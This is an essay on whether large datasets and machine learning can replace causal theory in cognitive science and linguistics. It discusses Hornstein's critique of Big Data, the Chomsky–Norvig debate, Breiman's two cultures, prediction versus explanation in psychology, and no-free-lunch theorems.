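# Big Data as hardware-enabled empiricism: can more data and faster computers replace causal theory in cognitive science?

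## The claim and the terms it uses

Big Data usually means very large digital datasets together with the computing power used to find patterns in them. Since about 2008, some writers on technology have argued that scientists with enough of both can stop looking for causes and work from the patterns alone. The argument matters to cognitive science, the study of how minds perceive, learn, reason and use language, because people now leave digital records of so much of what they do. One of its critics is Norbert Hornstein, a linguist at the University of Maryland. He works in generative grammar, the research programme Noam Chomsky began in the 1950s, which treats knowledge of a language as a system of rules in the speaker's mind. In a short blog post, *AI now*, published on 25 May 2016, Hornstein called Big Data "Empiricism on steroids".

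The first of Hornstein's two targets was a theory of how minds are organised, which he saw in the layers of deep learning. Deep learning often accompanies Big Data, and it means training neural networks with many layers to fit large amounts of data. On this theory, the bottom layer generalises over the input, the next layer generalises over those generalisations, and so on up. Linguists already knew this idea from the middle of the twentieth century, when many of them hoped for a discovery procedure, a mechanical method for deriving a grammar from a body of utterances, level by level. The linguist would group sounds into phonemes, phonemes into morphemes (the smallest meaningful pieces of words) and morphemes into phrases.

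According to Hornstein, generative grammar started from a demonstration that language does not work this way. Language has levels that interact, but no level is a summary of the one below it. For example, many Americans pronounce the middle consonants of "writer" and "rider" alike. A linguist who hears a *t* in one and a *d* in the other is relying on the words "write" and "ride", which belong to a higher level. Hornstein concluded that deep learning is wrong as a model of human cognition, and he expected everyone to see this very soon. His comparison is loose in at least one respect. Training adjusts all the layers of a network together, and errors at the top change the layers beneath, so the lower layers do not have to be finished before the higher ones begin.

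He also criticised a view of science that he said some people seem to hold. On this view, enough data makes the search for underlying causes outdated, because researchers can collect everything and the useful generalisations will emerge. Theories would then be "just compendia of data generalizations", and past empiricism's only problem would be that nobody could gather enough data fast enough.

### What the hardware adds

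Hornstein argued that cheaper memory and faster computation only let people do more of what they have always done, and do it faster, though he granted that this can make a difference. The best evidence that the method is old comes from a popular book on the other side of the argument, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier's *Big Data* (2013). It describes how Matthew Fontaine Maury, a US Navy officer, made charts from ships' old logbooks. He and twelve human "computers" divided the Atlantic into blocks of five degrees and tabulated the winds, waves and temperatures in each by month. By 1855 he had plotted 1.2 million data points, and his charts typically cut long voyages by a third. Captains could use them to predict the wind without knowing what caused it.

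Faster computers have also changed which patterns analysts can look for. When computing power was scarce, analysts of large datasets mostly looked for straight-line relationships, but now they can look for curves. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier cite a study by Harvard and MIT researchers of gaps in measles vaccination. The gaps narrow as people spend more on health care and then widen again among the richest, a pattern that a straight line would miss. Even so, Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier think the change owes less to hardware than to people turning so many more parts of life into data. Either way, the change is one of quantity, and the dispute is over whether a large enough change in quantity alters the nature of science.

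### Anderson's claim, and a milder one

In *The End of Theory*, Chris Anderson (2008), then editor-in-chief of *Wired* magazine, argued that more data and faster computers can replace causal theory. He started from the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful, and replied that companies like Google no longer needed models at all. Google ranked web pages by their incoming links without knowing why one page was better than another, and Anderson considered that good enough. He extended the point to science. With petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), he wrote, "Correlation is enough", and the routine of hypothesis, model and test was becoming obsolete. He listed linguistics, sociology and psychology among the things to throw out, on the grounds that we can measure what people do without knowing why they do it.

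Anderson's best practical example was the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced the DNA in ocean water from 2003 and in air from 2005. Venter found thousands of unknown species, each identified by a genetic sequence unlike any other in the database. Anderson admitted that Venter could say almost nothing about what these organisms looked like or how they lived. Venter had made a real discovery that the organisms existed, but nobody had explained anything about them yet.

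It is unclear whether anyone believed the strong version. Anderson credited Peter Norvig, Google's research director, with saying that one can increasingly succeed without models. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Norvig denied saying it, called it silly, and reported that Anderson told him later that summer, "I was going for a reaction." Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier also note that Anderson soon backed away from his boldest claim.

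The claim kept circulating after the retreat, though. In *Explanation, prediction and control* (2017), Hornstein attacked a newer *Wired* article and quoted as its main thesis a sentence containing the words "Correlation supersedes causation". Anderson had written that exact sentence nine years earlier. A related position also has careful defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Research and Big Data* describes how Domenico Napoletani, Marco Panza and Daniele Struppa defend "agnostic science", which means forecasting something without any general understanding of it. They do not claim that the forecasts amount to understanding.

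Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger proposed less than Anderson did. In *The Rise of Big Data*, an essay drawn from their book, they asked for three changes: use all the data instead of a sample, tolerate errors in it, and in many cases accept correlations instead of looking for causes. Their main example was Google's tracking of seasonal flu. Google's researchers compared the 50 million most common search terms from 2003 to 2008 with official records of flu outbreaks. After almost half a billion calculations, they found 45 terms that tracked the outbreaks closely, without having to guess why people typed them. They could then follow the flu in nearly real time, while the official figures ran a week or two late. The essay also mentions in passing that the system seemed to have overestimated the number of cases in December 2012.

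The book disagrees completely with Anderson about theory. It calls the idea that data can be analysed without a conceptual model ridiculous, because analysts already rely on theories when they choose their data and tools. It argues that causes lose their place as the main source of meaning but do not disappear, and that correlations are often an easy way to find out which causes deserve an experiment.

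Hornstein was not much reassured by the book. In March 2013 he answered it with a post of the same name, *Big Data* (2013), which quotes a passage urging society to shed "some of its obsession for causality". He read this as a plan to reform scientific practice, and called Big Data the modern form of classical empiricist method. That June, in *A suggested entry for "Big Data" in the philosopher's lexicon* (2013), he passed on a joke definition (the belief that any big enough heap of dung contains a pony) and complained seriously that Big Data moves the goal of science from understanding to control, and so erases the line between science and engineering. The complaint fits Anderson, but it fits the book less well, because the book urges society to shed only "some" of the obsession and keeps a place for causes. The view that Hornstein described in 2016, that the search for causes is unnecessary,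 is much closer to Anderson's magazine article.

### Two kinds of empiricism

Hornstein uses "Big Data" ambiguously, both for the datasets and for a belief about them, though using the datasets doesn't commit anyone to that belief. Even the first sense is a little vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that what counts as large changes with each generation of machines, and that some scholars prefer to define Big Data by researchers' ability to search, combine and cross-reference records from many sources.

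Hornstein uses "empiricism" for two doctrines. Empiricism about the mind is the view that minds learn mainly by picking up patterns in experience, with little built-in structure. Empiricism about science is the view that theories summarise observations and that scientists need not look for anything deeper behind them. He uses "rationalism" for the two opposing views, that minds have rich built-in structure and that science looks for hidden causes.

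*Two pictures of the mind?(brain)* (Hornstein, 2018) illustrates the rationalist case about minds with an example borrowed from the linguist Sam Epstein. A bee that watches another bee's waggle dance learns the direction and distance of a food source, but a person could watch the dance a million times and learn neither. What a creature can learn from data depends on the equipment it already has, and more data will not make up for equipment it lacks. An empiricist can accept all of this, since both sides agree that every learner starts with something. They disagree about how much, and about whether any of it is specific to language. In *Empiricism and Rationalism* (1977), Chomsky said that empiricists are inconsistent because they accept that the body consists of specialised organs whose basic character the genes determine, yet treat the mind as a different kind of thing.

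Empiricism about the mind and empiricism about science are separate doctrines, though Hornstein tends to present them as a single outlook in which the mind has no hidden structure and the world has no hidden causes. A neuroscientist might believe that children learn language by general-purpose association, and spend her career looking for the changes in brain cells that produce the associations. She is an empiricist about the mind, yet she is searching for hidden causes. Conversely, a zoologist who tabulates the many things newborn animals can do before they have had a chance to learn, and considers the table all the theory anyone needs, is an empiricist about science who accepts rich built-in structure. Evidence against one doctrine therefore may not count against the other. A network that learns English grammar from text alone is evidence about how much built-in structure a learner needs,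 but not about whether psychologists can do without causes.

### Prediction, control and explanation

A causal theory is an account of what produces a phenomenon and what would happen if something were different. A mechanism is more specific, consisting of the parts of a system and the way their interaction produces its behaviour. In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2021) describes the contrast between Big Data and causal theory as one between fitting data and interpreting them. He uses "interpreting" to mean using data to help work out the processes that generated them.

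Hornstein's example in *Explanation, prediction and control* is aspirin, which people took for headaches long before anyone knew how it worked. Bayer began selling it in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't show until 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation. Someone who had only noticed that people tend to feel better an hour after taking aspirin could predict that relief. A researcher who had given it to some patients and withheld it from others could also use it to control headaches. Vane could begin to explain the relief, and his finding also helped explain why aspirin can upset the stomach, since prostaglandins protect the stomach lining.

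In *Big Data*, Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier use aspirin to argue the other side. They suppose that some combination of aspirin and orange juice puts a deadly disease into remission, and say that patients should drink it and not worry about the biology. Hardly anyone would disagree, and Hornstein himself says that correlation is enough for many practical purposes. But the example assumes more than a correlation, because saying that the drink *puts* the disease into remission means that it causes the recovery. Hospital records showing that survivors had drunk more of it would not establish that, because patients who are less ill may find it easier to drink. The patients don't need to know how the drink works, but they do need to know that it causes recovery.

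A better example of bare correlation comes from Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier, who describe a 2012 contest to predict which second-hand cars would turn out to be faulty. Orange cars had about half the average rate of defects. A dealer who knows this can do well by buying orange cars, but, as Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier point out, an owner gains nothing by repainting a car orange. The dealer only observes the colour, while the owner intervenes, which means setting a variable from outside, and the correlation doesn't justify that. Hornstein's claim that reliable prediction brings a modicum of control therefore holds for the dealer but not for the owner.

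### Three questions

Whether more data and faster computers can replace causal theory in cognitive science is three questions, and people who argue about it tend to answer one and claim to have answered another.

The easiest claim to test is that scale can predict what people do, because researchers can hold back some of the data and measure how well a model predicts them. In 2017 Hornstein imagined, for the sake of argument, a program that perfectly matched native speakers' judgements of sentences. He denied that it would explain anything if nobody could understand how it worked.

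More data and faster computers can explain what people do only if the resulting model identifies what produces the behaviour, or at least how the behaviour would change under an intervention. Anderson held that science could advance without this kind of explanation.

Scale could help people find explanations even if it cannot explain anything itself. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier describe a project by Carolyn McGregor and colleagues at the University of Ontario Institute of Technology and IBM, who monitor premature babies through sixteen streams of data, about 1,260 readings a second. The software can detect signs of infection 24 hours before symptoms appear. It also revealed that, oddly, a baby's vital signs often become very steady before a serious infection. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier acknowledge that this is only a correlation, but it gives doctors a new puzzle to investigate.

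Hornstein did not object to this kind of use. A reader called Aaron, commenting on his 2017 post, suggested building rival assumptions about grammar into neural networks, fitting each network to the same speakers' judgements, and comparing the results. Hornstein agreed completely and said that nobody should disparage a tool because of its associations. Aaron admitted that he had not yet seen anyone do this. Another commenter, Willem, said that people had done it, so far "with modest setups and modest results".

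## Whether successful prediction counts as explanation

### Chomsky and Norvig

Linguists and computer scientists were already arguing about this question in 2011. At MIT's 150th-anniversary symposium on brains, minds and machines that year, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the success of probabilistic models of language, which use large bodies of text to estimate how likely a word or sentence is. Chomsky replied that they had had some successes and a lot of failures. He said their builders rely on a notion of success that he thought new in the history of science, one that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data".

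Norvig answered in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011). He agreed that engineering success is not the only goal of science, but he counted it as evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. He also denied that this notion of success was new, arguing that scientists have always spent most of their effort collecting facts. To check, he went through the latest issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes. He judged that every article and prize was more about modelling the world accurately than about providing insight, though he warned that he might be biased. One article he picked at random describes a new electrode for light-emitting diodes and reports the diodes' efficiency.

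The survey doesn't really answer Chomsky. Physicists' theories have to fit the measurement of an electrode, but nobody offers that measurement as a replacement for the theories. Norvig's idea of an accurate model is also very broad. He counts Newton's law of gravity as a trained model because experimenters have to estimate one number in it, the gravitational constant, from data. But Newton's law describes a force we cannot see, and Norvig himself believes Chomsky has no objection to models of this kind. They disagree about models with too many numbers for anyone to interpret.

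Norvig gives an example of what purely predictive models leave out. He tested the spelling rule "I before E except after C" on a trillion words of English text. "I before E" alone is right about 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers the figure to 75%, because spellings like "science" and "species" are more common than spellings like "receive". A model that stored the frequency of every four-letter sequence could be ten times more accurate, but Norvig accepts that it would offer no concise insight into how spelling works. A model that offered such insight would have to include sounds, syllables and the languages words came from.

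Norvig also imagines the justices of the US Supreme Court shaking hands before a session. Each of *n* justices greets *n* − 1 others, and every handshake involves two people, so the total is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. A table of the totals for zero to nine justices gives the same answers over that range. Norvig says that the formula and the table are the same theory, and that people could prefer the formula only for other reasons, such as its usefulness if Congress adds a justice. That reason matters more than he allows. The formula gives the right answer for ten justices (45) because it describes how the handshakes come about. The table doesn't describe that process, and making it more accurate wouldn't change this.

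Norvig is more convincing about what statistical models can do. Chomsky pointed out in 1957 that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and that the same words in reverse order are not, although English speakers had never encountered either. He used the pair to argue against simple statistical models of grammar. The computer scientist Fernando Pereira later trained such a model on newspaper text, and it assigned the grammatical version a probability 200,000 times higher. Norvig trained a cruder model on books published between 1800 and 1954, before Chomsky's sentence could have appeared in them, and found the grammatical version about 10,000 times more probable.

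The same models assign "Effective green products sell well" a far higher probability than either of the other two sentences. Norvig considers this an advantage, since a theory that only sorts sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical misses the difference. A critic could consider it a drawback, because a low probability doesn't show whether a sentence breaks a rule or is merely an odd thing to say.

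### Breiman's two cultures

Norvig thought the underlying disagreement was one the statistician Leo Breiman had described in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to a "data modeling" culture, whose members assume a fairly simple model of how nature turns inputs into outputs, such as a straight line plus random noise, and use data to estimate the numbers in it. The other 2%, along with many researchers in AI and biology, belonged to an "algorithmic modeling" culture. Its members treat the process as unknown, look for an algorithm that reproduces its outputs, and test the algorithm on new data. They do not expect the algorithm's form to resemble anything in nature.

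Breiman argued that statisticians who assume a model draw conclusions about the model, which may not hold for nature. Norvig illustrates this with a remark by James Martin, who led the Viking missions to Mars and said his job was to land on the model of Mars that the geologists had given him. Breiman also argued that on complex problems many models fit the data about equally well, so statisticians have no good way to choose the true one. He concluded that they should stop trying and settle for accurate predictions. But the existence of many equally good models is also a problem for anyone who treats accurate prediction as a sign of having found the cause, because if ten models predict equally well and describe ten different processes, at least nine of them are wrong about the process.

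Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, accepts Breiman's complaint that statisticians read too much into their models, but rejects his decision to put prediction first. Researchers in the algorithmic culture usually judge a model by cross-validation, fitting it to part of the data and testing it on the rest. A good score shows that the model will do well on new cases of the same kind. Kass, a statistician, thinks this is often all a business needs, but finds it "staggeringly strange in most scientific settings", where the findings that last are the ones that hold up in different situations. He quotes the statistician David Cox's 2001 reply to Breiman: "Often the prediction is under quite different conditions." One finding that has held up in different situations is that many cells in the visual cortex of primates respond best to stripes at a particular angle, which dozens of experiments have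 found, usually while the researchers were studying something else.

Kass also thinks that Breiman was wrong to treat every statistical model as a claim about a mechanism. In 1964 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used statistics to find out who wrote 12 disputed papers in *The Federalist*, a collection of essays in support of the US Constitution. Historians had narrowed the candidates to Alexander Hamilton and James Madison. Mosteller and Wallace measured how often each man used 165 selected words in papers he was known to have written, then compared the disputed papers with those rates. The evidence for Madison was decisive for ten papers and strong for the other two. Their model described word use with probability distributions, but nobody thinks Madison chose his words that way. The model identified the author, and so one cause of the text, without explaining how he wrote.

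### Bee science

Chomsky described the kind of science he preferred in an October 2010 lecture, which the linguist Mark Liberman recorded and quoted in *Straw men and Bee Science* (2011). Chomsky said that physicists look for the laws of motion by doing experiments, some of them only in thought, rather than by filming falling leaves and analysing the films statistically. He said that researchers who study how bees communicate likewise use contrived experiments far removed from natural conditions, and that none of them would collect a huge library of videos of swarming bees to predict what the bees will do next.

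Liberman, a former student of Chomsky's, agrees that the main motive of science is explanation and that scientists often have to set complications aside. But he disputes Chomsky's account of how scientists reach explanations, and he thinks bee research contradicts it. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize in 1973 for his work on bees, warned against studying simple natural phenomena with elaborate apparatus. He took up the subject because a distinguished scientist had concluded from laboratory experiments that bees were colour-blind. Von Frisch found this hard to believe because he knew from fieldwork how bees react to brightly coloured flowers.

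His student Martin Lindauer recorded how a single bee spent its time on each day of a 25-day life. In 2005 J. R. Riley and colleagues glued small radar transponders to bees and tracked the ones that had followed another bee's waggle dance. They could then measure how well the bees turned the dance into a route, but they tracked only 17. Liberman suspects they would have been delighted to have thousands or millions, and points out that digital records now give linguists data on that scale about human speech.

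This is a good reply to Chomsky about method, but it doesn't support Anderson's claim that science can do without theories. Riley's team knew what to measure because von Frisch had already worked out that the dance encodes direction and distance. One of Liberman's readers found a similar case in astronomy. Johannes Kepler derived his laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's large collection of observations. For decades, astronomers could use the laws to predict where a planet would be without knowing why the laws worked. The predictions didn't explain the planets' motion, but they gave Isaac Newton something definite to explain, which he later did with gravity.

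### A perfect imitation of a speaker

In *Explanation, prediction and control*, Hornstein attacked David Weinberger's *Wired* article "Alien Knowledge". The thesis Hornstein quotes from it is in Anderson's words, so it is poor evidence of what Weinberger thought.

Hornstein also quotes the article's line that "Knowing the world may require giving up on understanding it", and dismisses the "may" as a weasel word. He takes the article to propose that correlation on a large enough scale is understanding, but the line suggests that people might have to make do with knowledge they do not understand. Weinberger defended a view like this in a later essay for *Aeon*. The Berkman Klein Center's *Learn from machine learning* (2021) quotes his remark that the inexplicability of machine learning models is "not a drawback but a truth". On this view, the world may be predictable without being understandable,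 whereas Anderson thought that scientists could stop looking for explanations whether or not any existed.

Hornstein's own argument doesn't depend on what Weinberger meant. He imagines a program that matches native speakers' judgements of sentences without anyone knowing how it works, and he argues as follows.

1. Linguists want to know *how* speakers do what they do. They already know *that* speakers can do it.
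2. The program shows only that something can rate sentences the way speakers do.
3. Native speakers already show this, because they are perfect models of native speakers.
4. A program can help to explain how speakers do it only if people understand how the program does it.
5. Nobody understands how this program does it.
6. Therefore the program does nothing to explain how speakers do it.

Hornstein grants that the program might be useful, for example in answering telephones. He also predicted that deep learning would eventually fail as a general approach even in technology. It has not, but his argument does not depend on this prediction, because he assumes that the program works perfectly. Critics have since made a similar charge against Centaur, a model trained on ten million human choices. They say it models behaviour but not cognition.

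An older defence of computer simulation helps show what Hornstein thinks is missing. In 1963, the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum wrote that a simulation of human behaviour "will not operate if you forget anything" (quoted in Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025, *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*). A psychologist who explains a theory in words can skip a step she doesn't understand, but a programmer has to spell it out. This was a good reason to build simulations when people wrote every step themselves. Researchers who train a neural network don't have to work out the steps, so they can produce a working simulation without knowing its mechanisms.

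Commenters on Hornstein's post found several weaknesses in the argument. One suggested that a perfect imitation would show that ordinary computation can produce this part of human behaviour, with no "ghost in the machine". A native speaker can't show that, because a sceptic doubts that speakers are only computing. Hornstein asked how anyone could be sure that a ghost had not emerged from a system too complex to understand. Most cognitive scientists already believe that the mind computes, so they would learn little from such an imitation, but still more than premise 2 allows.

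Another commenter pointed out that a network can refute an overly general claim about what learning requires. Suppose a linguist says that nothing could learn a certain rule of grammar without built-in knowledge of phrase structure. If a network with no such knowledge learns the rule, the linguist is wrong, even if nobody can tell how the network did it. A child who learned the rule would not refute the claim, because nobody knows exactly what is built into a child. The commenter compared networks to aeroplanes, which are poor models of how birds fly but can disprove a bad theory of flight.

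Hornstein didn't dispute the logic but asked for real examples. He wanted to know whether anyone had trained a network on the kind of speech children hear, roughly three million sentences by his estimate. The commenter asked him to be patient. The reply shows that premises 2 and 4 are too strong, because the builders of a program know what they put into it and a counterexample doesn't have to be readable. But a counterexample shows only that a learner *can* manage without built-in phrase structure, and children might have it anyway.

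A third commenter argued that researchers can understand how a network learns without understanding what it has learned. They know its architecture and training procedure, even if the result is a list of five million numbers that nobody can interpret. Similarly, a theory of how children acquire grammars might be a good explanation even if nobody could read the grammars. Hornstein replied that networks seemed to need far more data than children get, and so were not good models of children. This differs from his original objection, which was that an opaque program cannot explain anything, whatever the evidence. He was now arguing that a particular explanation is false of human beings, which depends on how much data networks need. Another commenter doubted that they needed so much, since many researchers were training them on only a million words. He admitted, though, that the networks of the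 time failed to learn the grammatical relations between words properly unless they were trained on sentences already parsed into trees.

Aaron, the commenter who proposed building rival assumptions about grammar into networks, distinguished models that people commonly leave uninterpreted from models that nobody could interpret. He said that researchers rarely looked inside their networks, but he mentioned some who had. Adhiguna Kuncoro and colleagues argued in 2017 that their network had learned to treat each phrase as built around a central word, much as linguists do. Hornstein said it was great news if deep learning researchers didn't want their models to be opaque, and that he had been attacking only the people who defended opaque ones. Hornstein's argument therefore applies to a network only while nobody can work out what it is doing, and even then the network may serve as a counterexample.

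### Whether leaving things out distorts reality

Hornstein traces the dispute to two opposing ideas about idealisation, which means deliberately leaving out real complications to isolate a cause. He says empiricists think idealisation distorts. If there are no simple causes beneath the things we observe, a simplified model is only a summary, like a map, and every simplification loses information. On this view, scientists simplify because they cannot cope with everything at once, so bigger datasets and faster computers should make idealisation unnecessary.

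Hornstein holds the rationalist view that what we observe is the messy result of several simple causes acting together, and that scientists have to ignore most of the mess to see any one of them. Gravity works the same way on objects of any shape, but its strength is much easier to measure with two perfect spheres. Linguists similarly imagine a speaker with unlimited memory and perfect attention who has heard only good, uniform examples of the language. Experiments are valuable because they create data that bear on one cause. Recordings of everyday talk mix the effects of grammar with those of forgetfulness and distraction, which is probably what Chomsky meant by "unanalyzed data". If the rationalist view is right, collecting a million times more recordings would describe the mixture more precisely without separating its causes.

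Norvig differs from the empiricists Hornstein describes in that he, like Hornstein, cites the physics of ideal gases with approval. The ideal gas law ignores the movements of individual molecules, and Norvig says it gives an insight into gases that nobody could get from tracking them. He objects that physicists who ignore friction in one problem still consider it part of physics, whereas Chomsky wrote in 1965 that the observed use of language cannot be the subject matter of a serious linguistics. Norvig reads this as excluding the facts of language use from consideration, which is unfair because the same passage accepts observed use as possible evidence.

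One way to tell a good idealisation from a bad one is to put the missing complications back. Real gases depart from the ideal gas law, especially at high pressure. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals allowed for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, and his corrected law fitted real gases better. Linguists can try the same thing. Most people can't make sense of "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", although it follows the rules of English grammar (the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died). Linguists usually say that the grammar allows the sentence but the listener's memory fails. This is a good explanation if separate tests of memory predict which sentences people will find difficult, but not if linguists mention memory only when a sentence gives them trouble.

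Hornstein's defence also assumes that the ideal speaker and the real one use basically the same mechanisms, and Norvig gives a reason to doubt this. A speaker already knows what she means, so a theory of how she forms a sentence can perhaps do without probabilities. But her listener hears a noisy, ambiguous signal and has to work out what she most likely meant. If understanding speech consists largely of coping with uncertainty, a theory that treats noise like friction and leaves out the uncertainty omits what it was supposed to explain.

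They would probably disagree in the same way about dropped pronouns. Chomsky proposed in 1981 that a single setting determines whether a language lets speakers leave out subject pronouns. A Spanish speaker can say "Tengo hambre" ("have hunger"), while an English speaker has to say "I'm hungry". Norvig objects that English speakers drop pronouns too, and that no theory should put simplicity before accuracy. A defender of Chomsky could answer that English speakers drop them mostly at the start of casual sentences, as in "Can't complain", and that this has a different cause. A large collection of recorded speech would be very useful for checking that answer, but somebody has to propose the two causes first.

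### Judging psychology by its predictions

Some psychologists think their field should pay much more attention to prediction, even though they accept that its aim is explanation. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, argue that psychologists have produced many intricate theories of mental mechanisms that predict behaviour badly or have never been tested for prediction. Psychologists often write that one thing "predicts" another when they mean only that a model fits the data used to build it.

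A model can fit its original sample much better than it predicts new data. Yarkoni and Westfall describe a study of 50 people with 20 measurements that are unrelated to each other and only weakly correlated (0.1) with the outcome. On average, the fitted model will seem to account for 45% of the variation in the outcome, but it will account for only about 2% in new people. The model overfits, meaning that it fits chance features of the sample along with the real pattern. More data greatly reduces overfitting. With 200 people and five measurements that each correlate at 0.4, the two figures are 32% and 30%.

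Researchers can also overfit without a complicated model, by trying several analyses and reporting the one that works. Yarkoni and Westfall cite a 2011 study by Joseph Simmons and colleagues showing that moderate freedom of this kind can push the rate of false positives above 60%. Rocca and Yarkoni (2021), in *Putting Psychology to the Test*, add that psychologists rarely find out when they are wrong. A psychologist can misunderstand a standard statistical test for an entire career without noticing, because the mistake causes no obvious failure like the bridge collapse that may follow an engineer's miscalculation.

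Hornstein could reply that a true theory may predict everyday behaviour badly. The law of gravity is correct, but it doesn't help much in predicting where a leaf will land. This is a fair point about predictions outside the laboratory, where many causes act at once, but it doesn't apply to a theory that fails inside the laboratory. Yarkoni and Westfall are partly complaining about failures of this second kind. Many published findings disappear when other psychologists repeat the experiment under closely matched conditions.

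Yarkoni and Westfall still want psychologists to pursue explanation. They say randomised experiments should remain the standard way to establish causes, and they expect more attention to prediction now to lead to better explanations later. To show how prediction can provide clues, they describe a study in which Robert Whelan and colleagues predicted binge drinking in adolescents from many kinds of information, then left out one kind at a time. Personal history was far more useful than biology, although biology helped a little. Other researchers can use this result to decide where to look, but it doesn't establish what causes the drinking.

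Such clues are easy to overinterpret. Michal Kosinski and colleagues predicted the personality traits of over 58,000 Facebook users from the pages they had liked, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.43. That doesn't show that liking a page makes a person conscientious. Yarkoni and Westfall admit that the true model of a process may not be the best predictor. If the process is complicated and data are scarce, researchers will estimate many of the true model's parameters badly, and a simpler, false model can do better. Yarkoni and Westfall recommend methods that take advantage of this, such as the lasso, which penalises a model for the total size of its coefficients and so sets many small ones to zero. This often improves predictions, but a zero coefficient doesn't mean that the factor has no effect.

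Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, warns that researchers now constantly mistake models designed to predict for descriptions of causes, even though such models may be deliberately biased or too complicated to interpret. His warning is compatible with Yarkoni and Westfall's advice, since psychologists can use prediction to test their explanations without assuming that the most predictive model describes the causes.

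The sociologist Duncan Watts and his colleagues want the same model to both predict and explain. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) argued that accuracy and interpretability are complements, not substitutes. In *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, Hofman, Watts, Yarkoni and colleagues (2021) then sorted research by whether it aims to explain or to predict, and by whether it deals with a situation as it is or with a change to it. The table applies their four categories to an imaginary study of how people memorise lists of words.

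| | Aims to explain | Aims to predict |
|---|---|---|
| **Situation as it is** | *Descriptive:* do older people remember fewer words? | *Predictive:* how many words will this person remember from the next list? |
| **Situation changed** | *Explanatory:* do people remember more if they spread out their practice? | *Integrative:* how many words will this person remember on a practice schedule that nobody has tried? |

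Integrative modelling is the most demanding of the four because it requires both causal knowledge and accurate predictions. Watts's Computational Social Science Lab describes it as rare and reports that Hofman and colleagues suggest encouraging it by testing models outside their original domain or by alternating between explanatory and predictive work.

Hornstein's argument is most persuasive when applied to programs that predict only what happens under unchanged conditions. His imaginary program matches speakers' ratings of sentences under ordinary conditions, and a big enough table of sentences and ratings could do much the same. Suppose the program also predicted how the ratings would change if the speakers were tired or had grown up hearing a slightly different language. It would then be hard to deny that the program had captured something about what produces the ratings, and linguists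 would have good reason to try to find out what.

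## Whether data can be analysed without theory

Anderson ranked prediction above explanation, and he also thought that scientists could find their predictions without bringing any theory to the data, because with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves". Fernando Pereira replied on his blog that this was deeply confused. He pointed out that someone has to devise the algorithms that find patterns, and that the ones Anderson admired in biology depend on statistical models of the genome and of how species are related. Such a model limits the hypotheses that the computer will consider, though it doesn't fix the answer in advance. Pereira argued that without limits the patterns would be mere coincidences, and that a program would just memorise the data unless the limits came from scientific theories.

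Mathematicians can prove Pereira's claim that a learner needs limits, but it is much less clear whether those limits have to come from scientific theories.

### Why a learner needs assumptions

Suppose a psychologist wants to predict which words a person will remember. She classifies words as concrete or abstract, common or rare, and short or long, which makes eight kinds of word. A rule assigns "remembers" or "forgets" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. She tests six kinds and finds that the person remembers the three concrete kinds and forgets the three abstract ones. She hasn't tested the two kinds that are both long and rare, so four rules still fit her results.

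| Rule | Long, rare, concrete word | Long, rare, abstract word |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers concrete words | remembers | forgets |
| Remembers concrete words unless they are long and rare | forgets | forgets |
| Remembers concrete words and all long, rare words | remembers | remembers |
| Remembers concrete words, but the reverse for long, rare words | forgets | remembers |

For each untested kind of word, two of the four rules predict "remembers" and two predict "forgets". If the four rules are equally likely, any guess has an even chance of being right, although most people would bet that the person simply remembers concrete words. Testing a seventh kind would leave two rules that disagree about the eighth, so the odds would still be even. The number of kinds also doubles with each added yes-or-no variable. With 30 variables there are over a billion kinds, and a million observations would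 leave more than 99.9% of them untested.

David Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996. His result is one of several known as "no free lunch" theorems. As Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, every learner gets 50% of unseen cases right when its accuracy is averaged over all possible yes-or-no problems. A learner can beat chance only on some problems, and only by preferring some rules to others that fit the data equally well. Computer scientists call whatever produces this preference an inductive bias.

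Some philosophers have drawn strong conclusions from these theorems. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) reports Mel Andrews's argument that the theorems, together with the observation that scientists' theories shape their data, show that "theory-free" learning is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links the theorems to the need for expertise and judgement in matching a method to the data.

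### How little may be enough

Goldblum and colleagues accept the theorem but think it has almost no bearing on real problems. The theorem averages over all possible datasets as if they were equally likely, and nearly all of them are random noise with no pattern to learn. Goldblum and colleagues make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a very short program can print it. But at most one string in 512 has a program even ten bits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets usually compress far more than that, so a learner biased towards simple rules can do well on them. It will then do badly on other problems, but those hardly ever arise.

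To test how general such a preference is, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and turned each row into a small image, with one pixel for each variable. They gave the images to networks designed for photographs, which are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. That assumption made no sense for the tables, but the networks still predicted well. In another experiment, they generated sequences with GPT-2, an early language model, before it had any training. It was already more likely to produce repetitive sequences than irregular ones, so it couldn't have learned this preference from data.

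They also argue that software can do much of the expert's job of choosing a model. A program could test 100 million candidate models on 20,000 held-out cases and pick the best. That model's error on new cases would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the test. But somebody still has to judge whether the new cases are similar enough to the held-out ones for this to hold.

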